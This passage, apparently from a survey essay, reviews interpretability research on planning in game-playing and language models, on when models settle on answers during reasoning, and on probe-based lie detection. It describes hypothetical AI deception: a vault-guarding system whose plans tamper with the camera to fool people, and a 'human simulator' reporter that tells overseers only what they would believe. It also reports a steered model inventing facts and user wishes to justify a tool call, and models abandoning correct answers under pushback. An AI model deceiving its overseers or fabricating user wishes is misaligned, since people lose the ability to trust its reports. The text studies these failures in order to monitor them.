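Jenner and colleagues also traced how the information travels. Each attention step has several *attention heads* working in parallel, and each head sets how much information flows from every square to every other. In one head of layer 12, a single number governs the flow from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 numbers together. Finally, a probe given the first move's square correctly predicted the third move's square 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network. Together these results meet all the tests for a plan, at least on hard puzzles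 that Leela gets right. They don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. A probe could read the seventh move's square, but with low accuracy. The mechanism depended heavily on the type of position. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to, and its effect was larger when the line ended in checkmate. When the first three moves landed on three different squares, no single head had a strong effect.

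Cruz concedes that these experiments can't settle whether Leela plans or matches sophisticated patterns. The two may be compatible, since a collection of specialised circuits that represent future moves and use them to choose the present one still meets the definition of a plan. But it may be unable to plan in positions unlike those it trained on.

A network may not follow a plan found inside it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's final move-choosing stage to its earlier layers to see which move each would produce. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer produced the right move but the final output did not. Look-ahead was still working in these puzzles. A probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% for solved puzzles, and cutting the key attention link again reduced the probability of the right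 move. Most of the lost solutions were sacrifices, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead.

The late layers appeared to have learned to prefer safe play. When the researchers steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. This supports their explanation but isn't specific to it, because on a general set of puzzles the steered network also solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before. Whether or not the explanation is right, someone who had read only the look-ahead circuit would have predicted the wrong move.

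### Rhymes, articles and code

Language models also have to produce particular words at particular places. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) describe two ways a model could write the second line of a rhyming couplet. It could improvise, writing word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the rhyming word early and write the line to end on it.

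In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model answered "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began its reply. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed earlier words to fit. The researchers also inserted features for a new end word into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. This is backward planning, because the coming rhyme shaped the words before it. But the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, so either their tools missed some or the model does not always plan.

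Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, using their method of turning activations into text and back. The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted both versions into activations, and steered the model along the difference. When the steering was strong enough, the "rabbit" endings disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were garbled, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The edit evidently changed something that influences the rhyme but didn't give the model a coherent new plan. Replacing the activation outright had no effect on Opus 4.6, although it worked consistently on Haiku at the layer where the earlier researchers had located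 the plan. The plan in Opus may be in another layer or spread over several tokens.

Smaller models often do without a plan. Nainani and colleagues counted a feature as part of a plan only if it promoted a later token and suppressing it early removed that token from the output, while also changing the next token and at least one token in between. They gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, which replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature in the model met their criteria. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where cues about sound and compulsion ("had to") combined to produce it. A model can therefore complete the couplet either by planning or by improvising.

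The same small model does sometimes seem to plan when it writes code. Nainani and colleagues studied 60 programming tasks that the model had solved. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the rest. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which required the model to write the index "1". A feature promoting "1" was active several tokens before the model wrote it. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket early and never specified how to sort. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for a rhyme word, because "1" is a very common token. The researchers also note that some features that passed their tests promoted ten tokens, of which one appeared later in the code and the others seemed unrelated to the task.

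Hanna and Ameisen looked for an even simpler plan. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" before "accountant", so it needs some information about the noun to choose the article. Among five Qwen-3 models, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably wrote "an" where needed. The two smallest always wrote "a". Setting the features for the planned noun to zero made the models worse at choosing "an" but hardly affected "a", which suggests that the plan matters mainly when the default article would be wrong. On couplets, the larger Qwen models rhymed more than half the time and often represented the rhyme early, but they seldom shaped the line to fit it.

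Steering experiments are less conclusive. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering a model towards a particular noun also changed the article before it in all 23 models tested. When Hanna and Ameisen steered Qwen-3 with its planning features, the noun often appeared but "a" or "an" seldom did. The safest interpretation is that the ability to plan a word or two ahead is fairly common among language models, while planning a whole line around its last word is less common.

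### Several futures at once

All these experiments look for a particular future step, such as a route or a rhyme. A network might instead evaluate many possible futures together without ever selecting one. For example, a network choosing between left and right might represent two continuations after left, worth 0.9 and 0.3, and two after right, worth 0.7 each. If it scores each direction by the average, left gets 0.6 and right gets 0.7, so it goes right. It has not yet chosen between the two continuations after right, which have equal value.

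Editing a future would still change the present move. Changing the 0.3 to 0.6 would raise left to 0.75, and the network would go left. The network therefore has a plan by the definition, which requires only that representations of future steps help cause the present one. But there is no fact about what it plans to do after this move. A probe for "the planned next step" would fail or give a misleading reading, and a researcher who relied on it might wrongly conclude that the network acts by reflex.

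Real networks come close to this. Cruz studied 609 chess puzzles in which two lines were about equally good and Leela gave each a probability near one half. Disturbing the third move of one line often raised the odds of the first move of the other, as one would expect if the network were comparing them. Leela's network starts afresh from each new position, so a line it favours now does not persist as a plan for its next turn. The Sokoban network does carry a route forward, and it normally narrows several candidates down to one. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections through which directions suppress each other, two routes stayed active at once.

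Looking ahead is different from holding a plan. Evidence that a system represents and compares possible futures can explain its present action, but predicting its later actions also requires evidence that it has settled on one of those futures.

### From games to open-ended agents

The game experiments show that training can produce planning in networks that nobody designed to plan. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a different type of network that plays Sokoban and in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. But they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment, and Jenner and colleagues warn that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly.

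Games also make plans easier to find. A box in Sokoban can move in four directions, so researchers could list in advance everything a plan might contain, then check their reading against the finished game. There is no such list for an agent that spends a day repairing a large program. Its plans may involve things no one has trained a probe to detect, at levels of detail that change as it works. The language experiments are no closer to this case, because they deal with single words a short distance ahead.

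A language agent can also write down its plan and reread it later. Its activations then need to hold only enough to carry out the current part, while the rest of the plan stays in its notes or chain of thought. Failing to find a long plan in such an agent's activations is therefore weak evidence that it isn't following one.

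## Commitment as a settled choice

A network that compares several possible futures may not yet have a settled choice, meaning one it stably favours before expressing it. Confidence alone doesn't make a choice settled. A diner may be sure of the soup when she sees it at the top of the menu, then switch to the fish when she turns the page.

Commitment is also different from being right. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examines the errors Qwen2.5-VL-7B makes on multiple-choice questions about images. In 33.8% of these errors, the wrong option was already ahead halfway through the reasoning and stayed ahead to the end.

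Finally, an observer can sometimes predict an answer that the model has not settled on. A waiter who knows that a diner nearly always has soup can predict her order before she opens the menu. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports something similar in arithmetic. Models could often give the right answer when asked for it straight after the prompt, but they became less accurate partway through their reasoning, and the right answer became stable only near the end. The paper concludes that information about the answer was available to a diagnostic, which is a weaker claim than that the model had settled on it.

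### Measuring when an answer becomes stable

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, give a precise definition for questions with a fixed set of answers. Suppose a model must end its response with "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". At every token before the verdict, they compute how likely the model would be to write each verdict at that point. A phrase of several tokens gets the score

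S(phrase) = ln p(first token) + ln p(second token) + …,

where each probability takes account of all the text before that token. If several phrases count as "yes", S(yes) is the logarithm of their total probability. The difference between the two answers is

δ = S(yes) − S(no).

The model gives "yes" a share of the two answers' combined probability equal to sigmoid(δ). The answers are equally likely when δ is 0. "Yes" gets a share of about 0.88 when δ is 2, and "no" gets the same share when δ is −2.

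*Answer onset* is the first token at which a simple parsing program can tell from the text what the answer is. *Commitment time* is the first token before onset that meets three conditions:

1. The favoured answer is the one the model eventually gives.
2. The size of δ, ignoring its sign, is at least a threshold γ, which is 2 in the main experiments.
3. The favoured answer does not change again before onset.

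The *lead* is the number of tokens between the two:

lead = answer onset − commitment time.

Here is an invented response in which the model writes "yes" as its tenth token:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.4 | −2.6 | −0.8 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Share of "yes" | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

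At token 2 "no" is ahead with a share of 0.93, but from token 4 onwards "yes" stays ahead. The score first passes 2 at token 5. Its dip to 1.7 at token 6 doesn't matter, because the third condition concerns only which answer is ahead. Commitment time is therefore token 5, and since onset is token 10, the lead is 5 tokens.

A simpler test would be to restart the model partway through its output and see whether it reaches the same answer, but this would not show when Zhang and colleagues' model commits to an answer. Their model always picks the most likely next token, so if it is restarted after token 2, it picks the same third token as before, and so on to the end. It will answer "yes" from every starting point, including token 2, where it strongly favoured "no", so the test would date every decision to the first token, whatever was going on inside the model.

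### What the measurement found

Zhang and colleagues mainly studied Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. In most of the problems, the model filled in a five-line template that ended with its verdict on whether the sum of four numbers was even. One variant reworded the prompt, another replaced "yes" and "no" with "affirmative" and "negative", and a third asked which of two sums was larger. The lead averaged between 17 and 20 tokens in the three versions of the even-sum task and 31 tokens in the comparison task.

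Some of the lead in these figures probably covers text written after the answer was already clear. In the even-sum template, the model has to write "even" or "odd" on the fourth line, which reveals the verdict to a human reader, but the parser detects it only on the fifth. In a replication with stricter templates, the average lead was still positive but fell to between 3.5 and 13.7 tokens. The finding that the preference stabilises before the verdict therefore seems solid, but the number of tokens depends heavily on the format.

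The score follows the answer the model will give, even when that answer is wrong. Qwen3-4B got 10 of the 64 comparison problems wrong, and in 8 of those it had settled on its wrong answer an average of 18.6 tokens beforehand.

Commitment time can be found only in retrospect, because its definition uses the final answer. To test whether commitment could be detected as it happened, Zhang and colleagues tried treating a decision as made once δ had reached the threshold and the same answer had led for three tokens. This rule was right only 51 to 52% of the time on the even-sum problems, which is about chance, but 95% of the time on the comparison problems, where the preference changed sides less often. Rules tuned on earlier examples did much better, with 90 to 100% accuracy in the stricter replication, but they were tuned separately for each format.

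A linear readout of the activations also predicted the score δ, with a correlation of about 0.93 to 0.96 when it was trained and tested on the same prompt format. When the researchers trained it on other formats and tested it on the reworded prompt, the correlation fell to around 0.4. A readout trained on all the even-sum formats together worked well on each of them, so the information was present in every format but lay along different directions. A decision detector trained on one style of prompt therefore cannot be assumed to work on another.

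Steering had little effect. At the greatest strength tested, it moved δ by an average of 0.115 in the intended direction, while the average distance to the point where the answers are equally likely was about 2.6. It changed the favoured answer in 1.6% of states and never changed the answer the model wrote. This is weak evidence that the direction plays a causal role. The definition does not depend on that direction, since δ comes from the model's output probabilities, not a probe.

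### Decisions decoded before reasoning begins

Other researchers have looked for decisions earlier, before a model has written any reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model calls a tool, such as a weather lookup, or replies without one. They trained linear probes on activations taken from two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, just before the first reasoning token. On two sets of requests, When2Call and BFCL, the best probes predicted the model's eventual action with an AUROC above 0.90 for all four combinations of model and request set, and above 0.95 for three.

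They then took the average difference between activations that preceded a tool call and those that did not, and steered with it. By the paper's own summary, this flipped between 7% and 79% of choices, depending on the model and the set of requests. With reasoning switched on and the strongest steering, the rates were:

| Model and requests | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
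| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, the researchers steered with a direction for true and false statements from an unrelated task. It flipped no choices.

The reasoning often adapted to the new choice. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool changed the volume. Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music when it wasn't steered, but with steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two other language models judged such changes. They agreed on 58 of the calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, and in 53 of those they found that the model had invented facts, default values or user wishes. When steering suppressed calls on the same requests, the model more often hedged at length before giving up on the tool. These results don't establish whether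 reasoning text reflects its real causes in ordinary use.

The evidence does not clearly show that these models decide before they reason. The probes' accuracy dropped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and recovered by the end, and the first reading differed from the last in just under 20% of cases. Esakkiraja and colleagues also kept steering while the model wrote its reasoning, so the cases where steering flipped the choice don't show that the state before the reasoning was enough to determine it.

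The prompt may also make the choice predictable. The study's BFCL data combines requests that no listed tool can handle with simple requests that one can. If the model's internal state encodes only whether a suitable tool is available, a probe would still predict the model's action quite well, even if the model has not yet chosen to use the tool.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, interpret their probes in a similar way. They tested five small models on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Before the reasoning began, probes could predict the answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks. The researchers think the probes detect general concepts such as "implausible", which are enough to determine the answer in context, rather than a stored "my answer is A".

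Two further results support the idea that many of these answers existed before the reasoning. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 model-task pairs. Probes did worst on logical deduction, with AUROCs from 0.69 to 0.88, the task where reasoning tended to improve accuracy most. If the models worked out the answer while writing on that task, one would expect their early activations to contain less information about it.

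### Where in the reasoning the answer settles

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked answers through the whole chain of thought in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At each step they compared three predictions of the final answer: one from a probe on the activations so far, one from stopping the reasoning early and making the model answer, and one from a separate language model that read only the text.

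A linear probe on a single token did no better than chance here, but an *attention probe* worked. It takes a weighted average of activations from many positions and learns the weights.

On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions that often need only recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate almost from the start, while the text reader caught up later. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how the accuracy of the probe and the text reader changed over the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. GPT-OSS showed a weaker version of the same pattern, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227. Much of the reasoning on easy questions seems to come after the model has settled on an answer, whereas on hard questions the reasoning seems to help produce the answer.

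Even a high reading can be premature. In one MMLU question about Python, the probe's confidence in an answer based on Python 2 rose to 90%. DeepSeek-R1 then corrected itself in the text, because the question concerned Python 3, and the probe's reading changed too. The model wrote fewer reconsiderations and sudden realisations in responses where the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout (0.020 per step, compared with 0.045 in other responses). But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent timing between changes of mind in the text and shifts in the probe's reading.

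Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tried to find the single sentence at which an answer settles. They cut off the chain of thought after each sentence, made the model answer, and recorded its confidence pᵢ in the answer it gave after sentence i. The *commitment boundary* is the sentence with the largest rise,

pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

For example, if confidence is 0.30 before any reasoning and then 0.33, 0.31, 0.88 and 0.90 after each of the first four sentences, the boundary is the third sentence, where confidence rises by 0.57.

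Any sequence of numbers has a largest rise, so this definition would find a boundary even in a model whose confidence rose gradually. But in GPT-OSS 20B the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, and confidence stayed high after the boundary, which is evidence of a real jump. The researchers kept only responses in which reasoning had turned a wrong answer into a right one or otherwise clearly mattered to the outcome, so their results are weak evidence about easy questions that a model can answer at once.

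The boundary came early in Gemma 4, after 13 to 23% of the reasoning tokens on average, and later in GPT-OSS 20B, after 43 to 68%. Scalena and colleagues conclude that model family matters more than task difficulty, a different emphasis from Boppana and colleagues' findings. The two studies used different models and questions, so both could be right.

Finding the boundary by forcing an answer after every sentence is expensive. The researchers therefore trained attention probes on one set of maths problems, MATH-500, to recognise when the model had reached its final answer, and tested them on new problems from that set and on three other sets:

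| Model | Boundary found, MATH-500 | Boundary found, other sets | Too early, MATH-500 | Exact sentence, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 92% | 69–97% | 6% | 27% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62% | 98–99% | 16% | 15% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98% | 78–98% | 2% | 4% |

A boundary counts as "found" here even if the signal came shortly after it, as most did. The probes are good at detecting that a boundary has recently passed but poor at identifying the sentence where it occurred.

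After the boundary, the models often went on hedging and rechecking. Scalena and colleagues tested whether this text affected the answer by altering numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on competition maths problems. Changing 20% of the numbers after the boundary left the answer unchanged in 95% of cases, compared with 61% when they changed 20% of the numbers up to the boundary. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 72% and 27%.

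They call the later text *epiphenomenal*, meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. That seems too strong for the last result, where corrupting the later text changed 28% of answers, so the model was evidently still using that text. In normal use, its influence is hard to see because the later text agrees with the answer.

The arithmetic study may also have found late settling partly because of how it defined commitment. One wrong answer late in the reasoning was enough to postpone commitment in that study, whereas a commitment boundary depends on the largest rise in confidence. Studies that report when a model "decides" often measure different events.

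Much less is known about agents. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that preferences between actions sharpened gradually and usually stabilised well before the reasoning ended. Corrections to the agent's stated beliefs about its surroundings explained few of the changes in preference. Tracking those beliefs may therefore miss some of the reasons an agent settles on an action.

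### A choice that looked settled but was not

*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), a small study, shows how an early lean can differ from the eventual answer. Jo told Qwen3-8B that the user wanted to wash a car and that the car wash was 100 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. Across 210 responses, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and gave no clear recommendation in the other six.

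Jo then used a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Given activations from just before the recommendation, it answered "walk" for 15 of 22 responses (68%). On activations from unrelated prompts, it answered "walk" 17% of the time, so a simple bias towards that word can't explain the result.

Six of the 22 responses ended with "drive", and the reader answered "walk" for five of them. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it late. If so, the model was leaning towards walking in those five cases but was not committed to it in the sense used here.

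The reader may also have been wrong. These activations came from immediately before the model recommended driving, when one would expect its state to favour driving already. The reader's answers also depended on how the question was worded. Jo tested it on 16 responses that recommended walking, using activations that included the answer itself. It identified the recommendation only twice when Jo asked what answer the model was going to give, but 11 times when Jo asked whether the model would say "walk" or "drive". Because the result comes from six responses and an unreliable reader, it is best treated as an idea to test in a larger experiment.

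### The imminent-mention objection

Han, Kim and Jeon raised a more general problem in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (November 2026). A model that compares several candidate answers has to name them, and just before it writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to produce it. A probe that seems to read the final answer may only be reading the candidate the model is about to mention.

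To separate the two, they used puzzles in which several candidates play the same role in the text and only reasoning identifies the right one. They took the activation just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, at a point where it had not yet mentioned the right one. On the same activations, they trained one probe to predict the next candidate mentioned and another of the same design to predict the final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B the results were:

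| What the probe predicts | Accuracy | Accuracy by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Next candidate mentioned | .966 | .234 |
| Final answer | .221 | .186 |

Llama-3.1-8B gave a similar result, with .867 for the next mention and .240 for the final answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, the final answer became readable just before the model wrote it in its conclusion. Accuracy was .182 sixteen tokens before, .393 four tokens before and .857 one token before. A researcher who tested only the last position might have reported that the answer was encoded in advance.

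Han and colleagues checked whether the probe was simply too weak to find an answer by adding an artificial signal for the right candidate to the activations. At a tenth of the signal's full strength, the probe's accuracy for the final answer rose to .317. The probe can therefore detect that particular signal, but the model might encode its answer in some other way that the probe can't read.

They also report a counterexample on MMLU questions, where the order was reversed with the larger Qwen3-8B and an attention probe like that of Boppana and colleagues. At positions where the next option mentioned differed from the final answer, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by .628, while the probe for the next mention beat its own by .230. The final answer was readable even before the model had referred to any option. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's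 answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12%, so it was not just solving the questions itself.

The two experiments used different models, tasks, types of probe and positions, so it is not yet known which difference reversed the order. Han and colleagues tried a matched comparison, but their probes for the next mention failed to train properly on the puzzles. They do not treat that failure as evidence that the information was missing. They tested only models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the puzzle results cover only responses that ended correctly.

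Han and colleagues' causal tests were inconclusive. Steering failed its preliminary check. In a more exploratory test, they replaced the activation before one candidate's name with the activation from before another's. This made the model mention the other candidate in 70% of cases, but changed the final answer in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without any intervention. This result is consistent with the next mention and the eventual choice being largely separate, but they had not set a threshold in advance for how small an effect would count as none.

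The objection applies most directly to probes that read activations in the middle of the reasoning, when the model is naming candidates. The probes of Scalena and colleagues could in principle be detecting that the model is about to state a result, so their tests are worth repeating with the next mention as a rival target. The objection is weaker against the MMLU findings of Boppana and colleagues, because forced answers agreed with their probes and the counterexample used the same kind of questions and probe. But a strong reading of the final answer still doesn't show when the model settled on it, as the Python question illustrates.

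The objection does not apply to some other results. Esakkiraja and colleagues and Cox and colleagues took their early readings before any reasoning, when the model was about to begin a sentence rather than name an answer, though the prompt may make the choice predictable in those cases. Zhang and colleagues' δ and the commitment boundary are based on the model's own probabilities for an answer, without any probe. Jo's five "drive" responses are evidence against the objection, since a method that read the next mention should have answered "drive".

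### Stable, but open to argument

The definitions so far describe a preference that stays the same if nobody intervenes. They don't cover what would happen if someone gave the model a reason to change. Suppose δ passes 2 at token 5 and "yes" stays ahead until the model answers, but a good counterargument at token 6 would have changed the answer to "no". It is unclear whether the model was committed at token 5.

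Real models seem to hold choices of this kind, though flawed reasoning can overturn them. On questions about anachronisms, the models that Cox and colleagues tested usually kept their answers when the researchers removed the models' reasoning. When the researchers instead replaced the reasoning with a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer, every model changed its answer more than half the time.

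A model can change its answer without being given an argument. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked models a question and then challenged the answer eight times without offering new evidence, for example with "Are you sure?". Qwen3-32B went from a right answer to a wrong one on 12.0% of general-knowledge questions and 17.5% of a harder set. In about half of these cases, its reasoning still reached the right answer when it first gave a wrong one. With reasoning turned off, it changed its answer more than twice as often.

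It seems best to call a choice settled if it does not change during the model's actual run, and to state separately what would change it. A diner can have decided on the soup even if he would switch to the fish on hearing that the soup had run out. If "settled" meant that nothing could change the choice, hardly any choice by a person or a model would qualify.

Under this definition, a monitor that detects a settled answer can predict the model's output only if no new information arrives. That condition usually holds for an exam question, but an agent keeps receiving messages and tool results, any of which may change its choice.

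What reopens a settled choice would also matter. A model that changes its choice after sound objections but not after empty ones is responding to reasons, while one that changes it after both is just easily swayed. To tell them apart, an experiment would need to present the same settled state with a sound counterargument and an unsound one of similar length and tone. Cox and colleagues used only misleading reasoning, and Li, Krishnan and Padman used only challenges without new evidence, so neither made this comparison.

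## Belief and deceptive intent

A model can settle on an answer that it does not treat as true. For example, a system told to keep a password secret may settle on replying that it knows no password, and the timing of that decision does not show that the reply is a lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, uses a common definition in which a model lies if it makes a false statement while believing it to be false. In everyday usage, lying normally also requires an intention to deceive. A lie detector therefore has to find a belief that contradicts the statement and, under the stricter everyday definition, an intention to deceive.

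Since nobody can observe a belief directly, experimenters use substitutes. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. This test works well for facts such as the capital of France, but it does not work for facts that only the model is in a position to know, which are the ones people would most like to ask about.

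### What the model knows and what a person would say

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gave this difficulty a name and a standard example. In the example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show afterwards. The system then carries out a sequence whose predicted video people like. Some sequences lead to a good video because the diamond is safe, and others because someone has tampered with the camera or left a fake on the pedestal.

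The proposed remedy is a *reporter*, a second component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. A probe is a very simple reporter. People train it on cases they understand and hope that it will also answer honestly in cases they don't. The argument that this may fail runs as follows:

1. To predict the video correctly after tampering, the predictor must in some way represent the tampering.
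2. People can label only those training cases in which they can tell what happened.
3. In those cases, what happened and what a person would conclude from the video are the same.
4. One possible reporter, the *direct translator*, puts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. Another, the *human simulator*, works out what a person would conclude from the video. By premise 3, they give identical answers on all the training data.
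5. Training rewards only those answers, so it gives no reason to prefer the direct translator. If the people who write the labels make a mistake, it favours the human simulator, which reproduces the mistake.
6. When a plan is good enough to fool people, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

A reporter can pass every test people know how to set and still tell them only what they would have believed without it.

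Premise 1 is plausible for a predictor that is accurate about elaborate plans, though a real network might represent the tampering in a form with no simple translation. Premise 5 shows only that training might go wrong. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that direct translation is the natural thing to learn, because the predictor has already modeled the scene. But they want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they find one plausible way it could fail.

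One proposed repair is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then write the labels herself, since she knows what she did. This defeats a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an observer thorough enough to check for every trick a person could think of. Another is to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a reporter could satisfy this by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the video.

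Evidence from real models is more encouraging. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes language models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially on middle layers, usually gave the right answer even when the model's output was wrong. So at least some probes detect a model's knowledge rather than what it is about to write. However, the researchers could check this only because they knew the answers, and the vault example concerns questions whose answers nobody knows.

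### Searching for consistency without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed *contrast-consistent search*, which avoids any problems with human labels by not using them. Few researchers would now rely on it to find a model's beliefs, but the problems that made it fail also affect later methods.

The method turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No", and records an activation for each. It subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each of them, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the two words themselves do not stand out. A linear probe then assigns a probability p⁺ that the first text is true and p⁻ that the second is. Training adjusts the probe to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

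[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalises hedging.

Suppose that for "Are cats mammals?" the probe gives p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2. The first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, for a loss of 0.05. A probe that gave 0.5 to both texts would have a first term of zero but a loss of 0.25. The final probability of "yes" is the average of the two estimates, (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. None of these calculations uses the fact that cats are mammals.

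The method was right 71.2% of the time on average across ten sets of questions and five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA's internal states seemed to still carry information about the correct answers when its outputs became less accurate.

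Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, then proved that the loss is not specific to knowledge. A probe can output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, where h is any property that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether a question ends with the word "banana". The first term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second term is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The total loss is therefore 0, which is better than the 0.05 of the probe that detected knowledge about cats.

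The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. The experiments provide evidence of both. The researchers randomly added "banana" or "shed" to the end of each film-review prompt and ran the method on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The method's accuracy on whether the review was positive dropped to 50%, and in many runs it separated "banana" from "shed" perfectly. When the researchers instead inserted a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, the method mostly recovered her opinion.

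In a subtler version, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. In almost half of the runs, the probe then predicted Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies, although she had not yet given one. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that better methods will have the same problem. Representing what many different people believe helps a language model predict human writing, and each person's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own. They also caution that in the explicit version of the experiment, the probe may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched, rather than anyone's opinion.

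Later work has tried to fix parts of this approach. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) starts from the observation that removing the most prominent difference between the paired texts does not make knowledge the next most prominent. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) use a classifier with more than two classes instead of just true and false. This seems sensible, since there must be many sentences about which a model has no belief.

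### Whether a truth reading is a belief

Training on labelled statements does not solve the problem either. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on LLaMA 30B's activations for true and false statements about animals, cities and similar topics. The probes were 81 to 83% accurate on scientific facts, a topic absent from their training data, but only 37 to 41% accurate on negated versions of those facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A probe insensitive to the word "not" would produce a similar pattern. After further training that included the original facts and negated statements about companies, accuracy on the negated facts rose to between 53 and 60%, not much better than guessing.

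Part of the trouble is that a probe learns to predict labels. People can label only statements that they agree on and can check, and in such a collection "true" coincides with "true and commonly believed" and with "true and easy to verify online". This is the human simulator again, in a milder form. Consistency can't separate these properties. If C stands for "commonly believed", then for any statement x

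P(x and C) + P(not both x and C) = 1,

so "true and commonly believed" passes the same test as "true". When Levinstein and Herrmann ran contrast-consistent search on simple statements and their negations, it reached a low loss with accuracy between 50 and 57%, usually by detecting which sentence contained the negation.

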